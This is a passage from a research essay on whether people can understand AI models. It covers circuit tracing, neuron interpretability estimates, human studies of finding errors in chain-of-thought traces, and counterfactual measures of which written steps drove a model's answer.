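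The theorem is sound, but it is weaker than its conclusion might suggest. A program can always produce an answer by containing a copy of it, so an answer's complexity is never much greater than its length. The inequality therefore never requires an explanation of one response to be much longer than the response itself, and it sets practically no minimum length when a model outputs only "approve" or "refuse".

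Suzuki and Wang point out that an explanation of the whole model must be at least about as long as the explanation for any single input. For a model that writes text of ordinary length, this minimum is still far below 56 billion bits. It is not known whether a large network has an exact description much shorter than its parameters.

The theorem also depends on the environment being complex, and nobody can calculate the relevant complexity for a task such as conversation. Suzuki and Wang infer that it is high because no program wrote good text before large language models. They acknowledge that their definition ignores running time, so a short program that took a century to produce an answer would still count as a short explanation. The theorem does not limit partly faithful explanations. Suzuki and Wang recommend aiming for these and explaining the parts of a model's behaviour that matter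 for the task.

### What abstraction buys and loses

Abstraction can shorten an explanation by grouping cases and treating all the cases in a group alike. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) tested what people gain and lose from abstraction in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*.

In one of Sanneman and colleagues' tasks, every square of a five-by-five grid had a reward between −1 and +1, and people had to find the route that collected the most. They saw a map that merged the squares into between one and eight regions instead of showing all 25 rewards. One of the two properties the researchers measured for each map was complexity, the number of bits that a region gives about which square a person is on. If all squares are equally likely, a map with five regions that each cover one column has a complexity of about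 2.3 bits, compared with 4.6 for a map that shows every square separately.

Distortion is the average squared error in predicting a square's reward from its region. If a map merges a square worth +1 with one worth −1, the best prediction for both is 0 and the squared error for each is 1. A map that instead merged two squares worth +1 would be no more complex, and the squared error for those squares would be 0.

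Each of the 45 people in the analysis saw two maps, one for rewards scattered at random and one for rewards that fell steadily with distance from the best square. When the maps were more distorted, people were worse at ranking the rewards (correlations of −0.83 for random rewards and −0.97 for steady ones) and at choosing routes (−0.68 and −0.63). Ratings of mental workload were higher for more complex maps, though for the steady rewards alone the correlation was small and not statistically significant.

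In a similar task with colours, the results were weaker, and distortion did not significantly predict how well people chose routes. Sanneman and colleagues suspect that the display contributed to this, because people had to study the regions in one picture and apply them in another.

A good choice of groups can improve understanding without adding to the load. But Sanneman and colleagues knew the reward of every square and could use it to choose the groups. Anyone explaining a large network has to decide which differences to ignore before they know which ones matter. If a bank's model treats two late payments much more harshly than one, an explanation that puts everyone with fewer than three in one group will be easy to follow but will hide that difference.

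### Hours of work on one prompt

Researchers make similar groupings when they trace what happens inside a language model. They look for *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable concepts, and link them into *circuits* that lead from the prompt to the output. In one example, Anthropic researchers prompted a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas combined with features for its capital, and the model produced "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento", which is good evidence that the model was using the Texas features to reach its answer.

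This circuit is easy to hold in mind once somebody has drawn it, but drawing and understanding it is slow. In March 2025, Anthropic estimated that each circuit took "a few hours of human effort", even for prompts of only tens of words. The method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and some of what it showed may have been a product of the tools.

If 30 words take three hours and the time grows in proportion to length, a 3,000-word chain of thought would take 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks. The true figure could well be higher, because a longer text has many more connections between distant parts.

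Later descriptions are vaguer, but none suggests that the manual work has become quick. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) call grouping features into larger units a "time-intensive manual step" and give it to a language model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes earlier circuit analysis as typically needing substantial time and several researchers.

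Even a simple task can involve several circuits at once. When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, one path estimates the size of the answer while another works out its last digit, and the two then combine. A researcher who found only the first path could correctly describe part of the network but couldn't explain how it arrives at exactly 95.

### Readable neurons, and how many there are

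Networks were hard to trace partly because their individual units, or neurons, often seemed to respond to unrelated things, which made them hard to interpret. One well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore trained additional models to extract features from the neurons' activity, and studied those features instead.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that much of this tangle was a misreading. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detected a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

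He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates that, in one open language model, about 90% of them have one main function. About 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI rated only about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, though it used older tools and a different model.

The estimate of 90% depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a strict judge could count these as separate jobs. Cammarata presents the figure as a rough estimate from preliminary audits and the essay as a working hypothesis.

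Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers at Anthropic, reached a compatible result using a different method. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* examines what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated sets of prompts, about a password-cracking tool and about the fourth Gospel. In both cases it was contributing the word "John" to the output, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel's author. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

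Short descriptions of neurons also seem to contain useful information. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a judge model given only a neuron's description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate that neuron. The test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text, and the judge was an AI model rather than a person. Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations among one model's specialised neurons increased its prediction error by only 2.9%.

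A forum post by inneratom-ai (2026), *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, suggests that an inspector would still have too many neurons to read after setting aside the activations that hardly matter. It reports how many neurons 23 open models must keep for each token (a word or part of a word) if error may rise by the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share kept falls from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number kept rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons. The number also rises with size in the other three families of ordinary, non-specialised networks, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

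Reading descriptions of these roughly 286,000 neurons, at ten seconds per description, would take almost 800 hours, or 20 working weeks, for a single token. An inspector would not need all of the neurons to understand one decision, since many will be doing routine work such as grammar.

The descriptions would also leave out how the neurons affect one another. That many neurons form about 41 billion pairs. Most pairs probably have little direct connection, but someone would have to find the ones that do. Some interactions may involve more variables than anyone can relate in one step, though a reader would run out of time long before reaching that limit. Checking a single neuron often won't work either. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

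This helps explain how experts can disagree so widely about the same networks. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, replied to Cammarata that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% measure different things. A researcher could describe nearly every neuron and still be unable to explain more than a small fraction of what the neurons do together.

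Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed for a full account of the mechanisms inside models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that over the past year the team has moved towards work that can help with safety immediately or within about 18 months, and towards describing models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons concern urgency, and Lindsey does not report finding that a full account is impossible. One reason is that people may soon be able to learn less from what models write, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

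## Finding errors in a chain of thought

A chain of thought consists of ordinary sentences that a reader can follow from the top, but it can be harder to keep track of than a worksheet. In Slack and colleagues' worksheets, every box had its place in the calculation, and a number kept its value once a person had written it down. In a chain of thought, a model may assume something, correct it, try an approach, abandon it, and then use a figure from two pages earlier, so the reader has to remember which statements still hold.

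The reader also has to judge whether each step is right, which usually takes some knowledge of the subject. (Whether the text reflects the model's computation is a separate question.)

### A correction that gets lost

Suppose a language model applies the bank's rule list to the applicant from the earlier examples, whose file turns out to contain one more debt. It writes:

1. Income is $40,000 and debts are $10,000.
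2. There are two late payments. The first rule refuses people with three or more, so it does not apply.
3. The file also lists a car loan of $6,000, so debts are $16,000, not $10,000.
4. Income is below $60,000, so the second rule does not apply.
5. The third rule approves people with debts under $15,000 and at least two years in the job.
6. The applicant has worked for the same employer for three years.
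7. The first 18 months were on a temporary contract, which might not count.
8. Without them, the applicant would have only 18 months in the job and would fail this condition.
9. However, the bank counts temporary contracts with the same employer.
10. The applicant therefore meets the condition about the job.
11. Debts of $10,000 are under $15,000, so the applicant meets the other condition too.
12. The bank should approve the loan.

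The bank should refuse, because the applicant owes $16,000. Step 11 uses the $10,000 figure that step 3 corrected. Step 11 looks correct on its own, since $10,000 is less than $15,000. To catch the mistake, the reader must still remember at step 11 that the debts are $16,000, or at least that they changed. Between those steps, the reader has had to keep two conditions in mind, follow a worry about temporary contracts, and remember that the worry turned out not to matter.

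No step here comes near the limit of four variables that Halford and colleagues found. Step 11 only compares two numbers. But the reader may remember both figures for the debts and forget which one is current, much as Oberauer's participants remembered the words on a list but not their positions. Looking back helps only if the reader looks in the right place. Someone who checks step 11 against step 1 will find $10,000 there and feel reassured. It would be safer to write down the debts and cross out the old figure when it changes.

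To check step 9, a reader who doesn't know whether the bank counts temporary contracts has to look it up, and neither memory nor notes would help. If the model had never mentioned the car loan, all the steps would be consistent, and only someone who opened the file could find the error.

### What readers of long traces complain about

Real chains of thought, often called reasoning traces, can be far longer than twelve steps. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites a small reasoning model that averaged over 15,000 tokens on mathematical questions. At three-quarters of a word per token and an ordinary reading speed, one of these traces would take about 47 minutes to read once. The paper points out that people tend to skim long texts, and a skimming reader could easily miss a single corrected figure.

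In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models, aged 21 to 31, what makes traces hard to check. All but one said they reviewed traces sometimes or often. In an online survey, they read an example with errors, tried to understand it, and looked for the wrong steps and their causes.

Several of the nine users complained that the trace was too long and had no summary. Four said they couldn't trace premises to conclusions, which Chen and colleagues link to places where a model corrects itself, branches or goes back to revise something earlier. When looking for errors, one user started with the model's plan, another with key assumptions and results, and a third with repetitive passages. Users verified steps by searching the web or comparing them with what they already knew. They wanted a tool that would flag possible errors.

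Chen and colleagues describe the complaints about length as cognitive overload. They may be right, but "too long" could also mean tedious, and the survey did not test anyone's memory. Its purpose was to help plan software, and nine young enthusiasts are enough for that, but not to show how common each difficulty is. The complaint about premises is the most informative because it describes the problem in the loan example and would remain even if the reader had plenty of time.

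Larger groups also find raw traces tiring. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, 100 people rated several types of trace on five-point scales. They rated long traces from the DeepSeek model R1 the least interpretable, at 3.39, and gave them an average of 4.59 for cognitive load. Yet other models trained on these traces performed best, so the most useful text for training a model may be unpleasant for a person to check.

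### How many planted errors people find

Complaints do not show how many errors people miss. To measure that, researchers plant errors in traces and ask people to find them.

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested 125 undergraduates on solutions to school maths problems. Each student reviewed ten solutions, each four to seven steps long. Nine contained an error, and the student had to name the faulty step. Those who read an ordinary chain of thought judged 73.5% of the solutions correctly, found the wrong step 66.1% of the time, and took about 65 seconds per solution.

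This is a poor result for such easy material. Someone who marked every solution as wrong without reading it would have judged 90% of them correctly. The students probably didn't lack the necessary knowledge, since they had all taken mathematics beyond high school. They had no time limit, and the steps stayed on the screen. Some may not have tried very hard, but that can't fully explain the result, because other students did better when shown the same reasoning in interactive layouts.

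*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared six formats for a model's reasoning. The 50 participants, recruited through classes at Oregon State University, worked on school arithmetic, logic puzzles or questions that required combining facts from several passages. The researchers used 27 problems and planted errors in 42 traces. They describe the tasks as varying in complexity, but the traces averaged only about four steps, and the comparison below combines all three kinds of problem.

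| Format | What the reader saw | False alarms on correct traces | Planted errors located | Overall favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | An answer to a prompt that did not ask for reasoning | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Chain of thought | Plain step-by-step reasoning | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| Majority vote | A chain with the most common answer of five, and how many agreed | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
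| Plan first | A plan, then its execution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Subproblems | Smaller questions answered in order | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| Template | A general method applied to the problem | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but check plain chains of thought better. The evidence for the preference is weak, because the plan-first format beat the plain chain by only 13 votes to 11. People also thought that subproblems help with finding errors, and they may have been right, since they located 90.5% of the errors in that format. They raised more false alarms with it, 20.8% against 7.7%, but those rates probably come from only 5 readings out of 24 and 2 out of 26.

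The gap in locating errors between plain chains and plan-first traces is too large to dismiss easily, but it may not come from the format itself. The researchers acknowledge that each format used a different prompt, so the traces also differed in wording, length and detail.

The 95.5% figure probably greatly overestimates how well people check a chain of thought in ordinary use. Each participant looked for errors in six versions of a single problem, some with a planted error and some without. A wrong number in one version could stand out because it differed from the number in the others. The students in Zhou and colleagues' study saw each problem only once, and the errors were of nine types rather than two.

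Even in these short traces, many people did not notice changes of direction. Lim and colleagues asked readers where the reasoning moved to a different interpretation or approach. With the plan-first format, which separates the plan from its execution, 40% of answers were "none" or "not sure". These traces had only four steps and labelled the change, so readers who missed it seem likely to miss a change in a forty-step trace without labels.

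Layout does not always affect how well people understand AI reasoning. In *Reasoning Consensus* (2026), 18 graduate students read reasoning from four language models as a graph, a vote or a debate, and answered questions about the main argument and where the models disagreed. Their scores were similar for all three layouts, at 82%, 82% and 79%. Each student answered only two questions per layout, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also tested comprehension rather than the ability to find errors.

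### Contradictions stand out, omissions do not

Some errors put something in the text that a reader can notice, while others only leave something out. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how much this difference matters. They had a model explain step by step whether the behaviour in 400 everyday moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, was acceptable. They left some explanations unaltered, and in the others they removed an important step, added a contradiction, or added a detail found in neither the picture nor the text (a *hallucination*).

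Each of the 800 participants read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system with similar judgements.

| Explanation | Said there was an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
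| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People did not have to say where the error was, so some who answered "yes" had probably not found the planted one. If 15.5% of people would have reported an error whatever they read, about 28% noticed the omissions, compared with 60% or a little more for the other errors.

Some of the omissions may not have been failures of reasoning. Park and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention. People often leave out obvious premises, and a reader who fills one in correctly has not necessarily been careless. In the loan example, however, leaving out the car loan would change the decision, and the reader could not fill it in.

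Omissions were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined unedited explanations from six models. They report omissions in 56% to 68% of the explanations, but a further check in the same study found an overall error rate of only 23%, so the higher figures may be the share of errors that were omissions. Either way, omissions, the errors people miss most often, seem to be common.

People who missed an error gave the system an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the 3.23 for explanations without errors. Those who reported an error gave it 1.99. This suggests that readers lower their trust when they find a flaw, and that the main problem is getting them to find it. Even explanations without errors scored below the middle of the scale, so Park and colleagues' warning that explanations can foster blind trust seems exaggerated here.

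### Does a longer trace hide more?

Zhou and colleagues kept their solutions to four to seven steps because longer ones might overburden participants. The experiments that vary length don't establish how quickly error detection declines as solutions get longer.

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge a language model's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. Each answer was 42 to 150 words long and contained an analysis followed by a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven answers, the researchers changed the conclusion to a wrong one and left the analysis intact, so a careful reader could find the error by comparing the two.

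Friedman and colleagues estimate that people caught 25% of the wrong answers when they were short, 54% when they were of medium length and 31% when they were long. They had expected people to catch the most errors in medium-length answers. They suggest that short answers may give the reader too little to work with, and that long ones take more reading and more working memory.

The seven wrong answers were spread over three lengths, so there were only two or three at each length. The medium ones may have belonged to easier questions, and the 95% intervals are wide, at 36% to 71% for the medium answers and 17% to 49% for the long ones. Memory overload also doesn't easily explain the result for short answers. People accepted about 75% of the short answers that were wrong and 72% of those that were right, so they could not tell them apart even though there was very little to remember.

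*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 559 people solved ten logic problems like those in the American law school admission test. Everyone could consult a language model that got five of the ten right. One group saw only the model's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third read its full reasoning before deciding whether to reveal the answer.

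People with answers alone solved 6.18 problems on average, those with summaries solved 6.11, and those with full traces solved 5.46. The full-trace group used a different model because the other groups' model did not expose its full reasoning, so the length of the traces may not explain the lower score. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but participants could ask follow-up questions, and the models may not have answered those equally well. Having to press a button for the final answer may also have affected the result.

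People who read full traces rated their workload at 45.2 out of 100, compared with 43.9 for those who saw only answers and 45.6 for those who saw summaries. These differences were not statistically significant, though we would expect full traces to get a higher rating if they had overloaded people. People may have skimmed the long traces and so never felt the load. Participants in every group thought they had solved about eight problems, so those who read full traces overestimated themselves the most.

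### Persuasion, fatigue and missing knowledge

Someone can remember every step of a bad argument and still accept it because it sounds convincing. Park and colleagues tested this by adding words such as "might" and "perhaps" to some explanations and "definitely" and "clear" to others. People reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged explanations, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. A word like "definitely" adds almost nothing to remember, so working memory is a poor explanation for the difference.

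These percentages are well below the average for the three kinds of error, so they seem to include explanations with no errors. Confident wording may therefore make people less willing to report any error, real or imagined, rather than worse at spotting real ones.

Fatigue can't explain Park and colleagues' results, because each person read only one explanation. It is harder to rule out in Fernandes and colleagues' study, where the average session lasted between 43 and 59 minutes, depending on the group. Someone checking a 15,000-token trace would have to read for about as long to check a single answer.

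*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied people who mostly lacked the knowledge to check an answer themselves. High school graduates judged DeepSeek R1's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's elite engineering colleges. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

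| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people shown reasoning traces accepted far more right answers than people shown nothing, and about the same share of wrong ones. This doesn't support the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are right. The paper also says that only two-sided arguments helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21 percentage points with both traces and two-sided arguments. Two-sided arguments made people more cautious, which is useful when accepting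 a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

People's ratings of whether the traces helped them are better evidence of persuasion. When people said a trace had helped them understand how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time and correctly judged whether it was right 56% of the time. When they said it had not helped, they accepted the answer 36% of the time and judged it correctly 67% of the time. People may have rated a trace as helpful because they had already decided to accept the answer, but either way, feeling that you understand a trace is a poor reason to rely on it.

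Knowing the solution made a larger difference than seeing any explanation. People who saw only the answer judged it correctly 80% of the time when they said they knew the solution immediately, and 47% of the time when they said they could not solve the problem. A full trace raised the 47% to 59%. The 80% figure is imprecise because few people knew any solution immediately. Still, a reader who can't do the physics is unlikely to become a reliable checker merely by remembering more of the trace.

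### Measuring memory instead of assuming it

None of these experiments measured working memory. Friedman and colleagues mention it as a possible reason why long answers are hard to evaluate, and Zhou and colleagues refer to the cognitive load of dense text. Fernandes and colleagues collected workload ratings, as did *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, but these ratings don't isolate working memory, because people can also find a task demanding when it is dull, unfamiliar or badly laid out.

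The best direct evidence comes from code review, in which programmers look for defects in one another's changes to a program. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 software developers, 46 of them professionals, review one small change and two larger ones. They planted extra defects in the code and measured the working memory of 45 of the developers with a test in which people remember items while doing another task.

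Developers with more working memory were moderately better at finding *delocalised* defects, which a person can find only, or much more easily, by combining knowledge of several parts of the code. Working memory had almost no association with finding other defects. This is what we would expect if working memory matters mainly for relating distant parts. Noticing that step 11 uses the old debt figure again requires relating distant steps, unlike noticing an addition error within step 3.

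The result doesn't show that a larger working memory caused the better reviews, and other factors influenced the association. Baum and colleagues also conclude from the association's modest size that reviewers with average memories can still do useful work. Unlike a program, which should contain only what it needs, a chain of thought may include false starts that the reader has to remember to ignore. This would probably make distant errors harder to catch.

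A simple, direct test for chains of thought would be to move the correction in the loan example from step 3 to step 10, leave the rest unchanged, and see how many more people catch the mistake at step 11. If people with the least working memory benefit most, that would be good evidence that memory is the obstacle. Repeating the test with a running list of current values beside the trace would show how much notes can reduce the difficulty.

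Baum and colleagues found that developers caught a larger share of the defects in small code changes than in large ones. They also varied the order of the parts in the larger changes, expecting reviews to be more efficient when related parts were close together. The results leaned in that direction but were not statistically significant, and the researchers recruited fewer people than they had calculated they needed.

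## Judging which written steps drove the answer

A reader can confirm that every step in a chain of thought is right and still not know whether those steps produced the answer. Suppose the loan applicant's file contains a note from the branch manager recommending approval. The model writes that the debts are modest, that three years in one job suggest steady earnings, and that the bank should approve the loan. This reasoning may be sound, but if the model refuses the loan when the note is removed, then the note changed the decision, and the chain of thought never mentions it.

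A bad argument can also accompany a right answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that calculates the longest side of a triangle as 16 when it should be 13, and later uses 13 without comment. The 13 must have come from a calculation the model didn't write down. In *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), measures of unfaithfulness had no consistently clear association with whether the answer was correct, so a right answer is weak evidence that the text shows how the model reached it.

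Sometimes a reader only needs to know whether the reasoning is valid. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* mentions a famous open math problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026, and describes the science of AI reasoning as far from settled. Mathematicians can accept a valid proof without waiting for that science. A bank also needs to know which steps drove the answer, because the next applicant's file may not contain a note from the manager.

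### Removing a step and letting the model continue

The page does not show what caused what, so researchers measure it with a counterfactual test. A common version goes as follows:

1. Choose one sentence in a chain of thought and cut the text off just before it.
2. Let the model continue from there many times, and record how often it reaches the original answer.
3. Put the sentence back, cut the text off just after it, and let the model continue many times again.
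4. Compare the two rates.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, define a step's importance as this difference, which they call its advantage:

*A* = *Q* − *V*

*V* is the probability that the model reaches its original answer, measured just before it writes the step, and *Q* is the same probability measured just after. Suppose the model approves the loan in 80% of continuations that start just before the sentence about steady earnings, and in 90% of those that start just after it. The sentence's advantage, *Q* − *V*, is then 0.10.

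This can understate how much the answer depends on a step, because the model may write the same step again in many of the continuations. Suppose it does so two-thirds of the time, and approves only 60% of loans when it writes something else. The 80% is a weighted average of 90% and 60%, and the difference between writing the sentence and writing something else is 0.30. Du and colleagues prove that, in general, this difference equals *A*/(1 − *p*), where *A* is the step's advantage and *p* is the probability that the model writes the step anyway. If the model is almost certain to write a step, the step's advantage is close to zero even when the answer would be wrong without it.

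*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by counting only the continuations in which a sentence with a different meaning replaces the original. In one example, a model has to say how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It starts towards 20 by counting four binary digits for each 6. The right answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. In sentence 13 the model sets out to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of continuations that reach 19 rises sharply. An older test, which stops the model after each sentence and asks for an immediate answer, misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has not yet done the conversion.

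Across 20 traces from ten hard maths problems, Bogdan and colleagues found that sentences that set a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work influenced the final answer more than calculations did. Calculations were the most common type of sentence, so someone who checks a trace line by line will spend much of their time on sentences that matter less to the outcome. (They may still be right to do so, since a wrong calculation is wrong whether or not it was influential.)

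Deleting a sentence can give a misleading result because models often write the same idea again later. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found this in *Thought Branches*, so they kept resampling until the idea no longer appeared. They also found that inserting handwritten sentences had little effect on a model's decisions, while sentences with a similar meaning that the model had generated itself had much larger effects, possibly because handwritten sentences don't fit the surrounding text. Barez and colleagues note that an edited chain may be so unlike the model's usual writing that its behaviour becomes unpredictable. In that case, a change in the answer does not prove that the edited step mattered.

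These tests also take a great deal of computing. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences, so testing every sentence of an average trace, with 100 continuations each, takes more than 14,000 continuations. People would need much less computing if they could tell which steps mattered by reading the trace.

### People's guesses about influence

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps in a model's written reasoning influenced later ones. They used 15 primary-school maths problems and the reasoning that two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written for each. They deleted one step, had the model regenerate a later "target" step, and used a language model to rate how similar the new version was to the original.

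Each question showed the reasoning up to the target step, with four earlier steps marked. Only one of the four would significantly change the target step if deleted, and people had to pick it. As a hint, they also saw how the changed target step began.

The 80 participants answered 50 questions each and got 29% right, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant got 48%. Participants with a background in science or technology did no better than the rest, and neither did those who took longer over a question. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, and that answer was right on 10 of these questions, or 40%. (The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible with 25 questions.) Guessing would get about six right, so the shared answers were not clearly better than chance.

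Working memory is a poor explanation for these results, because the text stayed in view, the arithmetic was easy, and the researchers used no target later than the twentieth step to keep the load low. One question shows why the task was so hard. A shopper buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of the price. The model works out the total as $64 and then writes the target step, "Wait, is that right?" Most people thought the target step depended on the step that calculated the discounted price. The correct answer was the opening line, "Okay, let's see," because without it the model went straight on to state the total.

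The participants chose a step that the doubt could sensibly be about, as they would when interpreting a person's reasoning. But the test measured which deletion changed the model's next words, and nobody could have worked that out by reading more carefully.

The example also suggests that some of the measured influences are trivial. Levy and colleagues had the models always choose the most likely next word. If stating the total and expressing doubt were almost equally likely, deleting almost anything could have changed which came next, and the model might have answered $64 either way. In another question, the target step was "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and in the changed version the model began to calculate 25% of 16 instead, which is another way to do the same calculation. The study is good evidence that people can't predict a model's next sentence after a deletion, but weaker evidence that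 they misjudge what drove the answer, because it did not measure effects on the answer.

People did better on DeepSeek's reasoning (37.8%) than on Qwen's (20.9%). With only 50 questions across the two models, a few unusual questions could account for much of the gap. The difference is still a reason not to treat 29% as a fixed human limit.

### Would more memory help?

Du and colleagues measured how written steps affect the answer. In one geometry trace, a model writes two similar sentences questioning whether it has made a mistake. The first is about the problem setup, and the model's chance of reaching its eventual answer stays the same. The second is about the coordinates of one point, where the model finds a wrong sign, and the chance rises from about 52% to about 94%.

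Four Qwen language models, with between 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters, judged the importance of steps like these. Each judge received the question, the correct answer and the full response, and had to pick out the consequential steps, meaning those that changed the chance of the original answer by more than ten percentage points. Only about 2% of steps were consequential. On a measure that combines how many consequential steps a judge finds with how many of its choices are right, the best judge scored 0.065, compared with about 0.02 for chance. Measuring the steps' effects a second time gave a score of about 0.6, which is roughly the best any judge could achieve.

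A language model can process a whole response at once, without holding it in a store of about four chunks as a person must. If the model also fails to identify which steps drove the answer, that suggests the text lacks the information and that a larger human working memory would not help.

The judges' low scores don't establish this on their own. Language models can also lose track of details in long texts, and these judges were small by the standards of 2026. The larger ones did better when the researchers asked directly how important a step was. But when the researchers asked for the probability of the final answer at each point and calculated importance from that, judges of every size did no better than guessing. So at least some of the failure came from the judges and the wording of the question.

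Du and colleagues then trained models of the same four sizes on measured examples. These critics scored 0.28 to 0.30 on responses with wrong answers, about half the ceiling, so the text contains information that the untrained judges had missed. They scored only 0.065 to 0.10 on responses with right answers. Of the 0.5% of steps the critics rated most important, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong responses, but only 8% to 16% were in right ones. Part of the critics' success with wrong responses may come from an easy clue, since the consequential step was often the one that stated the final answer.

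The critics' results are stronger evidence than the judges' results that information is missing, because the smallest critic did about as well as the largest. If the difficulty were processing the text, larger critics should have done better. A much stronger critic, or one trained on more data, might still find clues that these critics missed.

A step's advantage also depends on what the model would have written without it, which the trace doesn't show, so even a very good judge is likely to be limited. For example, the importance of the second doubt in the geometry trace depends on whether the model was likely to find the wrong sign anyway. Someone who had seen the same model attempt hundreds of similar problems might have a good idea. More working memory would help a reader compare the first page with the ninth, but it would not reveal what else the model might have written.

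Du and colleagues did not test people, and other definitions of importance can also be useful. A reader who marks a calculation as essential because the conclusion follows from it may be right about the argument even if the calculation's advantage is zero.

### Where the text does the work

Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers without writing anything down, so anyone watching them do it on paper would see much of the real calculation. The strongest argument for reading chains of thought is that models also need to write out their work on hard tasks. Du and colleagues cite 2025 work by Scott Emmons and others, which found that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well.

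*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) provides direct evidence that written reasoning matters more on harder tasks. Jia and Mu took problems that a model had answered correctly, put an error into one step of its reasoning, cut everything after that step, and let the model continue. They counted the error as having spread if the model's final answer was wrong.

| Model | School maths | Knowledge questions | Hard reasoning |
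|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Changing a number or an operation led Gemma to a wrong answer in 64.5% of cases on multi-step arithmetic and 3.9% on school maths. Among the knowledge questions, which all had the same format, the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

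According to Jia and Mu, difficulty accounts for nearly all of the variation they could explain, and the type of error accounts for very little. This plays down a large exception in the multi-step arithmetic, where only 18.6% of the answers came out wrong when they inserted misleading statements instead of changing the numbers. The figures for hard reasoning are probably also too high. In a random sample, human annotators found that errors had spread in 24% of the hard reasoning cases, compared with 44% according to the paper's labels. The annotators' figures still rose with difficulty, from 0% for school maths to 15% for knowledge questions and 24% for hard reasoning.

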